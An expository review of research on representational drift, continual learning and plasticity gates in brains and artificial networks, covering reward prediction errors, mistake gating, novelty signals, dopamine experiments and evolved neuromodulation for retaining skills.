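Neuroscientists have also observed that the neural activity behind a stable skill changes over days or weeks in living animals. They call this representational drift. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines it as change in the activity for a task that accumulates over time without any change in performance, which excludes temporary fluctuations that return to their starting point.

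In one experiment, mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze they had already learned. Many neurons in their posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in navigation, fired mainly at one place in the maze. Of the neurons with a strong preference, 60 per cent changed their preferred place over two weeks and 80 per cent over 30 days, yet the mice performed as well as before.

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used these recordings to test whether the drift was confined to harmless directions. They fitted decoders, each a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, to estimate the mouse's position, speed and heading. A decoder fitted to one day did worse on more distant days. A single decoder fitted to several days worked better than purely random drift would allow, but significantly worse than decoders fitted to each day separately.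 So only part of the drift was harmless, and a brain area that read this activity through fixed weights would gradually lose accuracy.

Weight changes of only about 12 to 25 per cent per session were enough for the decoder to match decoders fitted to single days. The delta rule could also keep a decoder accurate, but it needed the mouse's true position to compute the error. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, found more generally that the best amount of corrective change is at most as large as the spontaneous change, and often smaller.

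Drift is widespread but not universal. Van der Veldt and colleagues list findings of drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish, with the fastest drift in the hippocampus and slower drift in areas close to the senses or muscles. But neural activity is exceptionally stable in bats that fly fixed routes. It is unclear how learning a new task affects drift in the activity for an old one. Additional tasks sped up drift in Pashakhanloo's artificial networks, but visits to new environments slowed it in one study of mice.

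Some of the observed drift may not come from synaptic change. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) shows that slow changes in how easily neurons fire can produce drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) attributes part of the drift to changes in how animals take in what they see. The recordings are therefore good evidence that behaviour can remain stable while neural activity changes, but weaker evidence about how much synaptic change a skill can survive.

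### Which models need correction?

Models of drift differ in what keeps the skill intact. Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, simulated weights that change at random but stay on the solution manifold, the set of weights that produce the required outputs. The model needs no correction because it rules out, by assumption, any change that would alter those outputs.

In the model, a neuron is silent for any input below one threshold and fires at its maximum for any input above another, so many input values produce silence or maximum firing, whereas only one produces a given level in between. Random movement therefore tends to find solutions in which most neurons are silent or saturated. Such neurons respond little to small weight changes, so noise and new learning disturbed the old outputs less after a period of drift than before. Continued change can thus make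 a skill safer, provided something keeps the weights among these solutions.

A Hebbian rule can keep a skill intact without any reward while synapses continue to change, as in Pashakhanloo's networks, if the skill depends on the features that the rule extracts. The rule itself corrects damage to the skill, so switching plasticity off would end the correction.

Other networks need an error signal. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, trained a network with small random disturbances to its weights. The network performed well as long as training continued, because the output weights kept adjusting to the changing hidden layer. When they froze the output weights and let the hidden weights drift without a learning signal, performance fell markedly. As in the example of two connections in a row, freezing only part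 of a network can destroy a skill that would have survived if every part had kept learning.

Micou and O'Leary (2026) argue in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* that the correction need not involve reward or known answers. They simulated a decoder that received the correct answers only on the first day and then used correlations among the neurons to identify which ones had changed. A fixed decoder eventually did no better than chance, while the adaptive one could stay accurate for much longer. It worked best when a few neurons changed abruptly and the rest stayed the same, because a large change is easier to distinguish from noise than many small ones. Recordings from mouse parietal and visual cortex contained such abrupt changes, which makes the idea more credible. However, Micou and O'Leary present the decoder as a best case, not as a description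 of the brain.

### The cost of stopping

A network with frozen weights cannot adapt when its environment changes. If the correct output for task A changes from 1 to 2, a frozen two-weight network stays wrong by 1. With the delta rule still on, the error shrinks by a fifth at each presentation and falls below 0.01 after 21 presentations. The CartPole networks benefited in the same way when plasticity began as the physics changed. Whether continued plasticity is worth the risk of drift depends on how often the environment changes and how noisy the learning signal is.

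Freezing is different from loss of plasticity, which sets in while a network is still training. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, distinguish two forms of this loss: the network may fail to fit new training data, or it may fit them but perform poorly on new examples. Researchers have proposed several causes, including inactive neurons and overly large weights. Training a network with its weights free to change shows whether it was frozen or has lost plasticity. A frozen network can then learn as well as it could before, while one that has lost plasticity learns worse than a new network.

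Liu and Mou found that much of the loss depends on how abruptly tasks change. In a common test, a network learns random labels for a set of images, then a new set for the same images. When Liu and Mou blended the old labels into the new ones in small steps, the network kept its ability to learn for longer. Their explanation is that a sudden change can leave the weights stuck in a poor solution to the new task, whereas gradual change lets them follow a good solution as it moves. Standard tests with sudden switches may therefore exaggerate the problem.

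Drift that leaves a skill intact can still contribute to loss of plasticity. In Natrajan and Fitzgerald's model, drift along the solution manifold made the weights larger, and networks that started with larger weights learned fewer new responses. The silent and saturated neurons that protected old skills also provided almost no gradient for learning new ones. Natrajan and Fitzgerald restored learning by first moving the neurons' inputs for the new task back into the range where they respond. This kept the old skills intact, but it required knowing which combinations of weights each task used.

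Common remedies for loss of plasticity are less selective. They reset little-used neurons, add noise or pull weights back towards their starting values. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that these methods do not prevent forgetting. They hypothesise that combining such a method with one that actively maintains old skills, such as replay, would let a network keep both its old skills and its ability to learn.

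## How would a reward signal switch learning off at mastery?

A reward-controlled plasticity gate would have to close once there was nothing left to learn and reopen when rewards changed. The main candidate for the controlling signal is the reward prediction error.

### Subtracting the expected reward

When the reward $R$ arrives, the critic subtracts the reward it expected, $b$, and the difference is the success signal $M$ that multiplies each connection's eligibility trace. The critic then moves its expectation part of the way towards the reward that came. On trial $n$,

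$$M_n = R_n - b_n, \qquad \Delta w_n = \eta\,M_n\,e_n, \qquad b_{n+1} = b_n + \alpha\,M_n$$

where $\eta$ is the network's learning rate and $\alpha$ is the critic's. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, with a running average of reward as the expectation, in simulated agents that live through changing seasons.

Suppose a network has mastered its task and earns a reward of 1 on every trial, but its critic has only just started and expects 0. The critic closes a fifth of the gap after each trial, so $\alpha$ is 0.2, and the trace is always 1. The success signal is 1 on the first trial, 0.8 on the second and 0.64 on the third. In general it is $0.8^n$, counting the first trial as $n = 0$, so it drops to about 0.11 after ten trials and 0.01 after twenty. If one unit is the learning rate times a signal of 1, the total weight change is at most

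$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} 0.8^n = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5 \text{ units}$$

With raw reward as the success signal, the weight would move by one unit on every trial, or 1,000 units after 1,000 trials.

The limit of 5 units does not depend on the reward being constant. Each success signal equals the change in the critic's expectation divided by $\alpha$, so with a constant trace the sum collapses to

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\Delta w_n = \frac{\eta\,e}{\alpha}\,\big(b_N - b_0\big)$$

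If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the expectation, and the weight cannot end up more than 5 units from where it began. The gate thus limits the unsupervised bias, the steady push from the average trace. A slower critic limits it less tightly, and with $\alpha$ at 0.01 the weight can move 100 units before the gate closes.

A success signal of zero means only that the critic predicts the reward correctly. A network that fails on every trial receives no reward, so its critic learns to predict none, and learning stops just as it does after perfect success. The same happens to a network that receives 0.5 every time for a mediocre response that never varies. Such a network can improve only if it sometimes varies its response and receives more reward than the critic predicted, so the gate depends on exploration to distinguish mastery from being stuck.

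The critic also plays a different part in different learning rules, as Frémaux and Gerstner explain. In R-STDP, the critic's expectation has to settle before the network can learn correctly. After that, the network learns slowly from the difference between better and worse trials. In temporal-difference learning, the critic instead estimates a value $V$ for each situation, meaning the future reward to expect from it, and the success signal at each step is

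$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Suppose an animal has learned to turn left in a T-shaped maze for food worth 1, and its critic gives both the junction and the left arm a value of 1. The signal at each step is the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Entering the left arm produces 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Reaching the food, which ends the trial, produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so neither step changes the weights any more.

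Frémaux and Gerstner conclude that a temporal-difference learner learns only while its critic's values are converging, which makes it the more natural candidate for switching learning off at mastery. On individual trials, however, learning stops only if rewards are certain. The temporal-difference learner is also faster, because a single trial usually moves its weights in the right direction, but its inputs must already represent the situations in a useful way.

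### The leak under uncertain rewards

Suppose now that the best possible response earns 1 on 90 per cent of trials and nothing on the rest, for reasons the network can't influence. A critic that has learned the odds expects 0.9. The success signal is then 0.1 after a reward and −0.9 after a failure, so it averages zero but is never zero on any single trial. Its variance is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A critic that keeps a running average also fluctuates a little itself, which raises the variance to

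$$\mathrm{Var}(M) = p\,(1-p)\,\frac{2}{2-\alpha} = 0.09 \times 1.11 = 0.1$$

where $p$ is the probability of reward.

If the traces vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, as they might under an unbiased rule such as R-max, each trial adds 0.1 to the variance of the weight. After 1,000 trials the variance is 100, so the accumulated change has a standard deviation of about 10 units. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of trials and reaches about 100 units after 100,000.

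The gate is much less effective against this random movement than against bias. Under raw reward, the same traces would give a standard deviation of 30 units after 1,000 trials, so the gate reduces the movement only to a third. With a constant trace, it reduces the change from about 900 units to at most 5. A better critic would hardly reduce the random movement, because even one that predicted the odds of reward perfectly would leave a standard deviation of 9.5 units.

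The learning rate determines whether 10 units matter. At a rate of 0.0001 they amount to 0.001, which is negligible for a weight of 0.5, but at 0.1 they amount to 1. The calculation also assumes that the weight doesn't affect the current reward, which is often true of the weights behind an old, unpractised skill. Soltoggio's two-part weights are one way to limit this remaining diffusion.

### An expectation left over from the old task

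The critic's old expectation can do harm when the task changes. Suppose the expected reward has reached 1 and the network then receives no reward on a new task. The success signal is −1 on the first trial, −0.8 on the second, and so on. With a constant trace of 1, the weight falls by 5 units in total, which cancels the 5 units it gained while the expectation rose from 0 to 1.

*Learning with Delayed Synaptic Plasticity* (2019) notes that a negative signal turns a Hebbian rule into an anti-Hebbian one. If the food in the maze moves to the right arm, an animal that keeps turning left weakens the connection between the junction and the left turn until it tries the other side. This unlearning is useful if the food has moved for good. But if the animal is in a second maze with a similar junction and will return to the first one tomorrow, it has lost a skill it still needs. The reward is zero in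 both cases, so the success signal can't be used to tell them apart.

Even correct responses can be weakened. If the new task's maximum reward is 0.6, the first perfect response produces a signal of −0.4, and a perfect performer with a constant trace loses 2 units before the expectation settles at 0.6. A critic that detects the new task and starts a separate expectation at 0 avoids both problems, because early failures then produce no change and the first success produces a strong positive signal. However, the critic must be able to detect that the task is new.

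Signals that can be negative make adaptation fast. Yamada and Chao (2025), in *Joint encoding of "what" and "when" predictions through error-modulated plasticity*, simulated 1,000 spiking neurons with fixed connections between them, so that only the weights to the outputs could change. A cue preceded one of two events, each with its own delay, and the network had to predict which event would come and when. The learning rule for timing multiplied the sending neuron's activity by the signed timing error and by an attention gate. Once an event had occurred, the gate allowed changes only for the output that represented it.

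After 100 trials, the experimenters swapped the two delays or the two probabilities. The prediction error jumped and then fell, and by the end of the next 100 trials it was well below its level at the start of training. But the cue was the same before and after the switch, so the network could give the new prediction only by replacing the old one. The experiment measured how quickly the network adapted but did not test whether it could still recall the earlier timing.

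### Learning only from mistakes

A gate can also respond to mistakes directly. In the earlier two-skill example, such a gate would have kept continued practice of skill A from damaging skill B. Pache and van Rossum (2026) tested this idea on networks that classify images in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning*. They were mainly interested in energy, because lasting synaptic change seems to use a lot of it in animals. In one experiment they cite, trained flies that then went without food died 20 per cent sooner than untrained flies.

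In the basic test, a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to recognise handwritten digits, one image at a time. Ordinary training changes the weights after nearly every image, even when the answer is right. Under the simplest gate, which Pache and van Rossum call pure mistake gating, the weights change only when the answer is wrong. The network soon classified all its training images correctly, and its weights then stopped changing.

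Stopping at that point made performance on new images fragile. With small learning rates, the network never reached the higher accuracy targets on the test images. Updates stopped as soon as each training image was on the correct side of the boundary between two categories, so the boundary could lie very close to some of them. A slight change to one of those images could then flip the answer. Ordinary training keeps pushing the boundary away from the images after the last mistake. Larger learning rates reduced the problem because each correction went further than was needed to fix the mistake.

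Switching learning off at the first sign of mastery can therefore stop a network too early. Like Soudry and colleagues' photograph classifier, it may have mastered its practice examples but still have more to learn about the task.

Pache and van Rossum fixed the simple gate by recording past mistakes. The program keeps a yes-or-no entry for each training image, which changes permanently to "yes" the first time the network gets the image wrong. From then on, the weights change whenever that image comes up, even if the answer is now correct. This version could reach the higher accuracy targets and needed 50 to 80 per cent fewer updates than ordinary training. The saving appeared across the useful range of learning rates, so it was not simply the effect of a lower learning rate.

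The saving was larger in a test with up to 240,000 digits, where the gated network reached 98 per cent accuracy with 12 per cent of the usual number of updates. It needed more images but made no update on most of them. When the experimenters blurred the digits, which made the task much slower to learn, the gated network needed about 20 per cent of the usual updates. It also finished with smaller weights.

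Most images never caused an update. After five passes through 60,000 digits, the network was 98 per cent accurate and its memory held only 7,190 images. It had learned to recognise most of the rest from related images. Pache and van Rossum checked every image after every step and found that the network's answer switched between right and wrong an average of 216 times for images in the memory and 34 times for skipped images, mostly early in training. Examples of a single task therefore often interfere with each other while a network learns, and the gate did not prevent this.

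The test most relevant to forgetting used 100 images for each of nine digits and many times more for the tenth. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the nine rare digits fell as the tenth became more common. Pache and van Rossum attribute this to overwriting, caused by continued weight changes for a digit the network had already learned. Gating with a memory made the fall much smaller, because the common digit soon caused few mistakes and therefore few updates.

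Pure mistake gating protected the rare digits even better, because it avoids the repeated updates caused by images of the common digit that enter the memory. Part of this advantage was an artefact, since images of the common digit began to repeat once that digit was more than about 60 times as frequent as the others. Pache and van Rossum suggest clearing the memory now and then in such cases. The memory that makes the network reliable on new images also lets overpractice do more damage.

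In that test, all ten digits remained in the training data. A second test came closer to learning tasks in sequence, and there the gate gave no protection. A deep network learned seven categories of photographs, reached 96.2 per cent accuracy, and then trained on those seven together with three new ones. When all its layers could change, accuracy on the old categories dropped as the new ones were introduced. The gate made almost no difference to the accuracy curves for either the old or the new categories. New categories produce many mistakes, so a gate that opens on mistakes lets through the updates that cause forgetting.

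The network kept the old categories best and learned the new ones fastest when most of it was frozen and only the last block of layers and the output could change. In partly frozen networks, mistake gating roughly halved the number of updates needed for the same accuracy. It saved no updates when the network learned the photographs from scratch, because the network got nearly every image wrong at first, and each of those images entered the memory.

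The method also fits poorly with how engineers usually train large networks, because they compute each update from a batch of examples. A gate on the whole batch can close only if every answer is right. At 99 per cent accuracy, a batch of 128 examples has no mistakes about 28 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent accuracy this happens about once in 700 batches.

All of these experiments were supervised, meaning the network received the correct label for each image. The label set the direction of each weight change, and the gate controlled only whether the change happened. A reward signal has to control both. If a reward-modulated rule learned only from failures, it would have to find the right response by elimination. Pache and van Rossum's results support the idea that needless updates can cause overwriting, but they don't show whether a reward-based gate would remove those updates as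 cleanly.

### Novelty as a gate

Some things are worth remembering even though they bring no reward. Frémaux and Gerstner describe a network that recognises apples and sees a banana for the first time. The failure to recognise it triggers a novelty signal, which strengthens the connections among the neurons that respond to the banana. The connections that represent the apple receive the same signal but do not change, because their neurons are not active together. Once the banana is familiar, the signal stops. Such a network avoids the constant overwriting that fills up a Hebbian memory.

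A novelty signal can arrive at the same moment as the activity it affects, so it depends less on an eligibility trace than a delayed reward does. However, it switches learning off once the activity is familiar, which may happen long before mastery. Someone who has played the same piano piece badly for a year finds nothing new in it but still has plenty to learn. Conversely, an irrelevant but novel sight would switch learning on while a mastered skill was in use.

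A network can also combine reward with information about its own state. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, gave a network a second, smaller network that controls its plasticity. This controller receives the activity of the last hidden layer together with a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. It turns them into a single number $m$, and the plastic weights $P$ change according to

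$$P(t+1) = \lambda P(t) + \eta\,m\,h_i\,h_{i-1}^{\top}$$

where $h_{i-1}$ and $h_i$ are the activities of the two layers the weights connect. Nobody programmed the controller to compute a prediction error. Its weights came from gradient descent over many simulated lifetimes, each with new items to learn.

In one task, the network had to choose the higher of two items from a hidden ranking. It practised only on pairs that were adjacent in the ranking and had to infer the order of the others. Comparisons with related models that lacked particular components implied that the network's control of its own plasticity was essential to its performance. However, a gate can be useful without closing at mastery. Even when $m$ is zero, the weights keep decaying if $\lambda$ is below 1, because the gate applies only to the second term of the equation.

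### Gating by the clock

In time-modulated Hebbian learning, the passage of time determines when or how strongly the weights change. The rule needs no critic and no measure of success:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,g(t)\,x_j\,y_i$$

where $g(t)$ is a schedule that the designer fixes in advance. It may fall steadily, or it may switch between 0 and 1.

*Incremental Attractor Neural Network Modelling of the Lifespan Retrieval Curve* (2025) models which periods of life people remember best, using a learning rate that falls with age. The rate starts at about 0.25 and declines exponentially towards a floor of 0.015. The floor lets the network keep storing recent memories. If the floor is very high, memories from later life form a separate bump in the retrieval curve, because plasticity at that age outweighs the declining part of the learning rate.

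Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, switched learning on and off on a schedule. Small networks with artificially evolved Hebbian rules controlled their simulated robots. After each update, the program rescaled the weights in each layer so that the largest had a size of 1. In one set of tests, the experimenters varied how often updates happened. With one update per second, the weights settled in 99.9 per cent of runs. With 20 per second, one for every controller step, they settled in only 21.4 per cent. Averaging the neurons' activity over 20 steps before each update raised this to 92.9 per cent.

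Weights counted as settled if their average change over the last 95 per cent of a run was less than nine-tenths of the average over the first 5 per cent, so they could pass while still changing a good deal. The study also did not test whether the robots forgot anything.

It did find a case where switching plasticity off harms performance. In a simulated running robot with fast updates, the weights oscillated at the same frequencies as the robot's movements, and reward dropped sharply when the experimenters interrupted the updates during a run. The changing weights had become part of how the robot ran, so a gate that closes at mastery would be a mistake for such a network. With slower updates and averaging, the interruption made little difference.

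Any clock lowers plasticity on a fixed schedule, whether or not the network has learned anything. Suppose plasticity shrinks by 1 per cent on each trial. If the network masters its task on trial 20, about four-fifths of the scheduled weight change is still to come. If a new task begins on trial 1,000, plasticity has fallen to 0.004 per cent of its original level, and the network can hardly learn it. A prediction error adjusts to both situations, but it requires a critic.

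### What dopamine does

Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release widely across the brain, is the best-known biological candidate for a prediction-error signal. In monkeys, dopamine neurons fire briefly in response to rewards and to stimuli that predict them. According to Frémaux and Gerstner, the neurons' activity relative to its resting level is consistent with reward received minus reward expected. The response to predictive stimuli, which are not themselves rewarding, suggests something like the temporal-difference signal.

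Experiments on an effect called blocking show that the signal influences learning. An animal first learns that one stimulus predicts a reward. The experimenter then presents a second stimulus with the first, followed by the same reward. Because the animal already expects the reward, the signal is missing and the animal learns little about the second stimulus. When researchers restored the signal by artificially triggering a burst of dopamine activity, the animals did learn about the second stimulus. Both results fit well with the idea that the signal gates learning. But the experiments tested whether animals form a new association, not whether the absence of dopamine protects an old one.

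Studies of brain tissue show that dopamine also affects plasticity at individual connections. In slices of the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, blocking dopamine receptors prevented spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Frémaux and Gerstner also describe a summary of older work on connections from the cortex to the striatum, in which high levels of dopamine strengthened connections, low levels weakened them, and intermediate levels left them unchanged. These effects roughly match those of a success signal that can be positive, negative or zero. However, many of these experiments kept dopamine at a constant level, so they provide little evidence about the effects of the brief, well-timed signals in the models.

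Timing was the subject of Brzosko et al., in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*. They worked with slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. They made the receiving neuron fire 20 milliseconds before each input arrived, 100 times in a row, which normally weakens a connection. They then added dopamine after different delays and measured the strength of the connection as a percentage of its original level:

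| Treatment after the pairing | Final strength |
|---|---|
| Dopamine within 1 minute | 169% |
| Dopamine after 10 minutes | 94% |
| Dopamine after 30 minutes | 59% |

Dopamine therefore turned weakening into strengthening if it came soon enough. When it came after ten minutes, it only cancelled the weakening, and after thirty minutes it had no effect. Without pairing, dopamine did not significantly change the connection. It also did not reverse the weakening of a connection whose input was silent while the dopamine was present.

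These results are good evidence for something like an eligibility trace that lasts far longer than the few hundred milliseconds usual in models. However, the samples were small, with 6 to 12 recordings for each figure in the table, and the slices came from very young brains. The direction of the effect also differs from the simplest three-factor rule, in which a positive signal would increase the weakening.

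Brzosko et al. also found that blocking dopamine receptors did not stop plasticity in the hippocampus. Connections still weakened, to 63 per cent of their original strength in one test. Removing the dopamine signal closed the gate in the striatum but left it partly open here. In terms of the model, the rule for such a connection looks more like

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(M + c)\,e$$

where $c$ stands for the plasticity that remains without dopamine. A perfectly predicted reward makes $M$ zero, but the weight still changes. The constant acts like the offset that kept R-STDP from learning in Frémaux and colleagues' simulations.

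Dopamine neurons respond to novelty as well as prediction error, and other chemicals, including acetylcholine and noradrenaline, also alter plasticity. An animal's synapses could therefore keep changing after it has mastered a skill, even if its prediction error is zero. To show that the dopamine signal protects memories, an experiment would have to keep animals practising a mastered task, add dopamine each time the expected reward arrived, and then test whether an older skill suffered more than in untreated animals.

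## Do networks with evolved or learned plasticity gates forget less?

Some networks with evolved or learned gates do forget less, but the clearest gains come from gates that confine learning to one part of the network, and those gates don't have to close once the network has mastered a task. A designer chooses the formula for a prediction-error gate, but in most of the studies below, an evolutionary algorithm or gradient descent shapes the gate over many simulated lifetimes, so it can take whatever form works best.

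### Evolved gates for summer and winter

The foraging task of Ellefsen and colleagues rewards a creature for remembering which foods are poisonous. Summer and winter alternate for three years, and the same foods stay poisonous throughout. Each season lasts five days, and the creature meets all four of that season's foods once a day. A creature that still knows the summer foods when summer returns doesn't have to try the poisonous ones again. Eating everything or nothing scores 0.5, and eating every nutritious item and no poisonous ones scores 1.

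The networks contain ordinary neurons, which pass on activity, and modulatory neurons, which control learning in the neurons they connect to. Neuron $i$ adds up its modulatory input to get a signal $m_i$, and its ordinary incoming connections then change:

$$m_i = \phi\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{mod}} w_{ij}\,a_j\Big), \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,m_i\,a_i\,a_j$$

Here $a$ is a neuron's activity, $\phi$ keeps the signal between −1 and 1, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.04. This is a three-factor rule, except that each neuron has its own signal instead of all neurons sharing one, so learning can be on in one part of the network and off in another.

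Two inputs signal reward and punishment after the creature eats. The design has no critic, and the reward input turns on after every nutritious meal, even a predictable one. Over 20,000 generations, evolution determined which neurons were modulatory and how they connected to the rest. In half of the runs, selection also favoured networks with fewer connections. Ellefsen and colleagues expected this to produce modules, clusters of neurons with many connections among themselves and few to the rest of the network.

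| Median score | With connection cost | Without connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Modulation, with weights reset every season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| No modulation | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Among the networks with modulation, the connection cost cut the median number of connections from 82 to 35.5. The reward and punishment inputs ended up in a different module from the food inputs in 31 per cent of the runs with the cost, compared with 4 per cent of the runs without it.

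Ellefsen and colleagues tested memory directly in the 50 best networks from each group. They let the networks learn the winter foods for 50 days, then exposed them to summer foods for 20 days and repeatedly tested them on the winter foods with learning switched off. The networks that had evolved under the connection cost kept more of what they had learned about winter and also learned summer better. Either modules or simply having fewer connections could explain this, since the two went together.

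The middle row of the table comes from a control experiment called forced forgetting. The experimenters evolved new networks whose plastic weights were reset to random values at every change of season, so no network could benefit from remembering. The advantage of the connection cost disappeared. Without the cost, the resets raised the score from 0.78 to 0.91, so what these networks carried over from the previous season had evidently hindered new learning more than it helped. With the cost, the resets lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.91, so memory of earlier seasons added only about 0.03. Most of the cost's advantage of 0.16 therefore seems to come from removing a hindrance to new learning. This breakdown is approximate, because each condition had its own evolved networks.

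### Why the networks without a gate can't settle the question

In the runs without modulation, the experimenters fixed $m_i$ at 1, which leaves a plain Hebbian rule. These networks scored 0.72, compared with 0.94 with modulation. They must have been doing badly within each season, whatever they remembered from the last one, because the forced-forgetting networks scored 0.91 with no memory of earlier seasons. The drop from 0.94 to 0.72 therefore doesn't measure how much forgetting the gate prevents.

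Such a rule does not depend on success, so it is not surprising that these networks learned little and had little to forget. Ellefsen and colleagues call it uninformative to study forgetting in them. To measure how much a gate reduces forgetting, an experimenter would need to compare how much of the old skill remains in gated and ungated networks that master each season equally well. The results do show that modulation was necessary for good performance on this task, and that a connection cost improved retention in networks that already had modulation.

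### A separate region for each season

Ellefsen and colleagues had hoped for networks with one module per season, but evolution did not produce them. Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, built the separation in. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and placed a source of modulation on either side of the network, in imitation of chemicals that spread through brain tissue. Feedback on summer foods controlled the left source, and feedback on winter foods controlled the right one. The modulation at neuron $i$ was

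$$m_i = \phi\big(a_s\,g(d_{is}) + a_w\,g(d_{iw})\big)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_w$ are the activities of the summer and winter sources, $d_{is}$ and $d_{iw}$ are the neuron's distances from them, and $g$ is a bell-shaped function that drops to zero beyond 1.5 units. A source's activity was 1 after a nutritious meal, −1 after a poisonous one, and 0 if the creature had not eaten or the season was wrong. With a source at 1, the formula gives a modulation of about 0.94 right beside it, 0.23 at a distance of one unit and 0.02 at the edge. The sources were six units apart, so no neuron was within range of both.

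Velez and Clune compared these networks with others that evolved their own modulatory neurons, as in the earlier study. They also simplified the task. Each food was a pattern of three values, each 1 or −1, and only one value determined whether the food was nutritious. For example, foods with −1 in the first position might be nutritious in summer, and foods with 1 in the second position might be nutritious in winter. The same foods appeared in both seasons, so the correct response to a food could change.

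The experimenters ran each final network through 80 new lifetimes and tested it at the end of every season with learning off. A network had perfect recall if it gave the right response to every food for both summer and winter. The creature has not yet seen winter at the end of its first summer, so perfect recall is possible after only five of the six seasons, and the expected maximum is 400 times across the 80 lifetimes. Networks with regional modulation achieved perfect recall a median of 395 times without a connection cost and 381 times with one. Networks with ordinary modulation achieved it a median of 84 times, with or without the cost.

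Even 84 overstates their memory, because the summer and winter rules happened to be identical in 14 of the 80 lifetimes, and those 14 lifetimes, at six seasons each, account for all 84 cases. From one season to the next, networks with regional modulation retained 91.8 per cent of the seasonal rules they knew, and networks without it retained 29.6 per cent. The same coincidence probably explains most of the 29.6 per cent. At the end of life, with learning off, the median score was 1 with regional modulation and 0.75 without it. A network that knows one season and performs at chance on the other scores 0.75.

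Every network in this experiment received feedback about its meals, so a reward signal alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. It also mattered where the signal allowed learning to happen, and records of the weight changes support this explanation. With regional modulation, the connections that carried the summer response changed in summer, and a different set changed in winter. With ordinary modulation, winter learning also changed connections that the summer response depended on. A few networks with ordinary modulation evolved well-separated pathways for the two seasons and also forgot less, which suggests that the separation itself protects the skill.

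The successful gate stayed open even after a creature had learned its foods perfectly. The creature still gets feedback of 1 after every nutritious meal, so the active region stays plastic. The other season's skill survives because its connections are out of range.

The most serious objection is that the feedback revealed the task. Summer and winter feedback arrived through separate channels, so the season had already been identified outside the network. The network also had a separate output for each season, and the experimenters read only the relevant one. It therefore never had to determine which season's rule applied to a given food.

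This objection is less serious for the comparison between the two kinds of modulation, because the ordinary networks had the same seasonal feedback and separate outputs. However, the ordinary networks had to evolve wiring to use this information, while Velez and Clune positioned the two sources by hand. In preliminary experiments they let evolution position and connect the sources, but this worked poorly because stray connections made the signals respond to both seasons or the sources ended up too close together. The study is strong evidence that regional gating can prevent forgetting in a small network, but it gives little reason to expect such gating to develop without a designer's help.

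### Choosing where to learn by novelty

In *Controlled Forgetting*, Allred and Roy (2019) designed a gate that controls where networks of spiking neurons learn. They trained the networks on handwritten digits one class at a time, first all the zeros, then all the ones, without returning to earlier classes. The networks received no labels and no signal that the class had changed. The gate is inspired by dopamine, but it responds to novelty rather than reward.

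Each neuron's weights act as a template for the images that make it fire. If an image matches no template, the ordinary neurons stay silent, which allows a special neuron to fire. This neuron excites all the others and raises their learning rates. The first neuron to respond inhibits the rest, which returns their learning rates to normal. As a result, usually only one or a few neurons learn the new image.

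The special neuron also influences which neurons these are. Its connection to a neuron weakens every time that neuron fires, so the special neuron excites rarely used neurons most strongly. The network still forgets, because its size is fixed and new templates have to replace old ones, but it tends to lose the templates it has used least.

Allred and Roy froze the weights after each new digit and tested the network on all the digits it had seen. The largest network, with 6,400 neurons, reached 95.36 per cent accuracy after all ten digits. Across seven network sizes, learning the digits in sequence reduced accuracy by an average of 1.17 per cent compared with learning them mixed together. These figures measure how well the templates survived. After training, they worked out which digit each neuron stood for by using images that included the earlier digits, so the test would not detect damage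 to a readout learned during training.

The protection depends on having spare neurons. In a demonstration with 100 neurons, the network had run out of rarely used templates by its fourth digit and began to overwrite useful ones. Too much practice also harmed small networks. With 400 neurons, raising the number of passes through each digit from 1 to 20 reduced the final accuracy on the training images from 87.5 to 73.9 per cent. With 6,400 neurons and the same firing threshold, it fell only from 95.4 to 95.2 per cent. Allred and Roy suggest that extra practice in a small network reinforces unusual examples and leaves less room for the next digit. The novelty signal did not prevent this because it only boosts learning above the normal rate, and neurons that recognise a familiar image keep adjusting their weights at that normal rate.

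### Adapting fast is different from remembering

Fast adaptation means performing well soon after a change, whereas retention means still performing well on the old task before any further practice. Only a test with learning switched off can distinguish them.

In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) studied adaptation using Lifelong Neural Developmental Programs, which are evolved rules that change both the weights and the wiring of a network. The rule for each connection uses the latest reward and the states and activity of the two neurons that the connection joins. Other parts of the program add and remove connections.

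In one test, the network moved along a corridor of five cells with food at one end. After each attempt, the food had a 50 per cent chance of switching ends. Most of the evolved networks returned to where they had last found food and, if it was gone, tried the other end, which is an optimal strategy. Networks that could not change during their lifetime failed to adapt. The study included no retest of an old task, and the corridor task involved nothing worth retaining, because knowing where the food used to be doesn't help once it has moved.

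Many of the networks in the study changed a great deal during a short early period and hardly at all afterwards. Networks that had evolved to balance a pole over five episodes also performed consistently when the experimenters let them continue for ten. Evolution can apparently find rules that nearly stop changing a network once it has learned, even without a built-in critic, so a gate may be able to close by itself. But the networks practised the pole task throughout, so these results don't show whether they would retain a skill they had stopped using.

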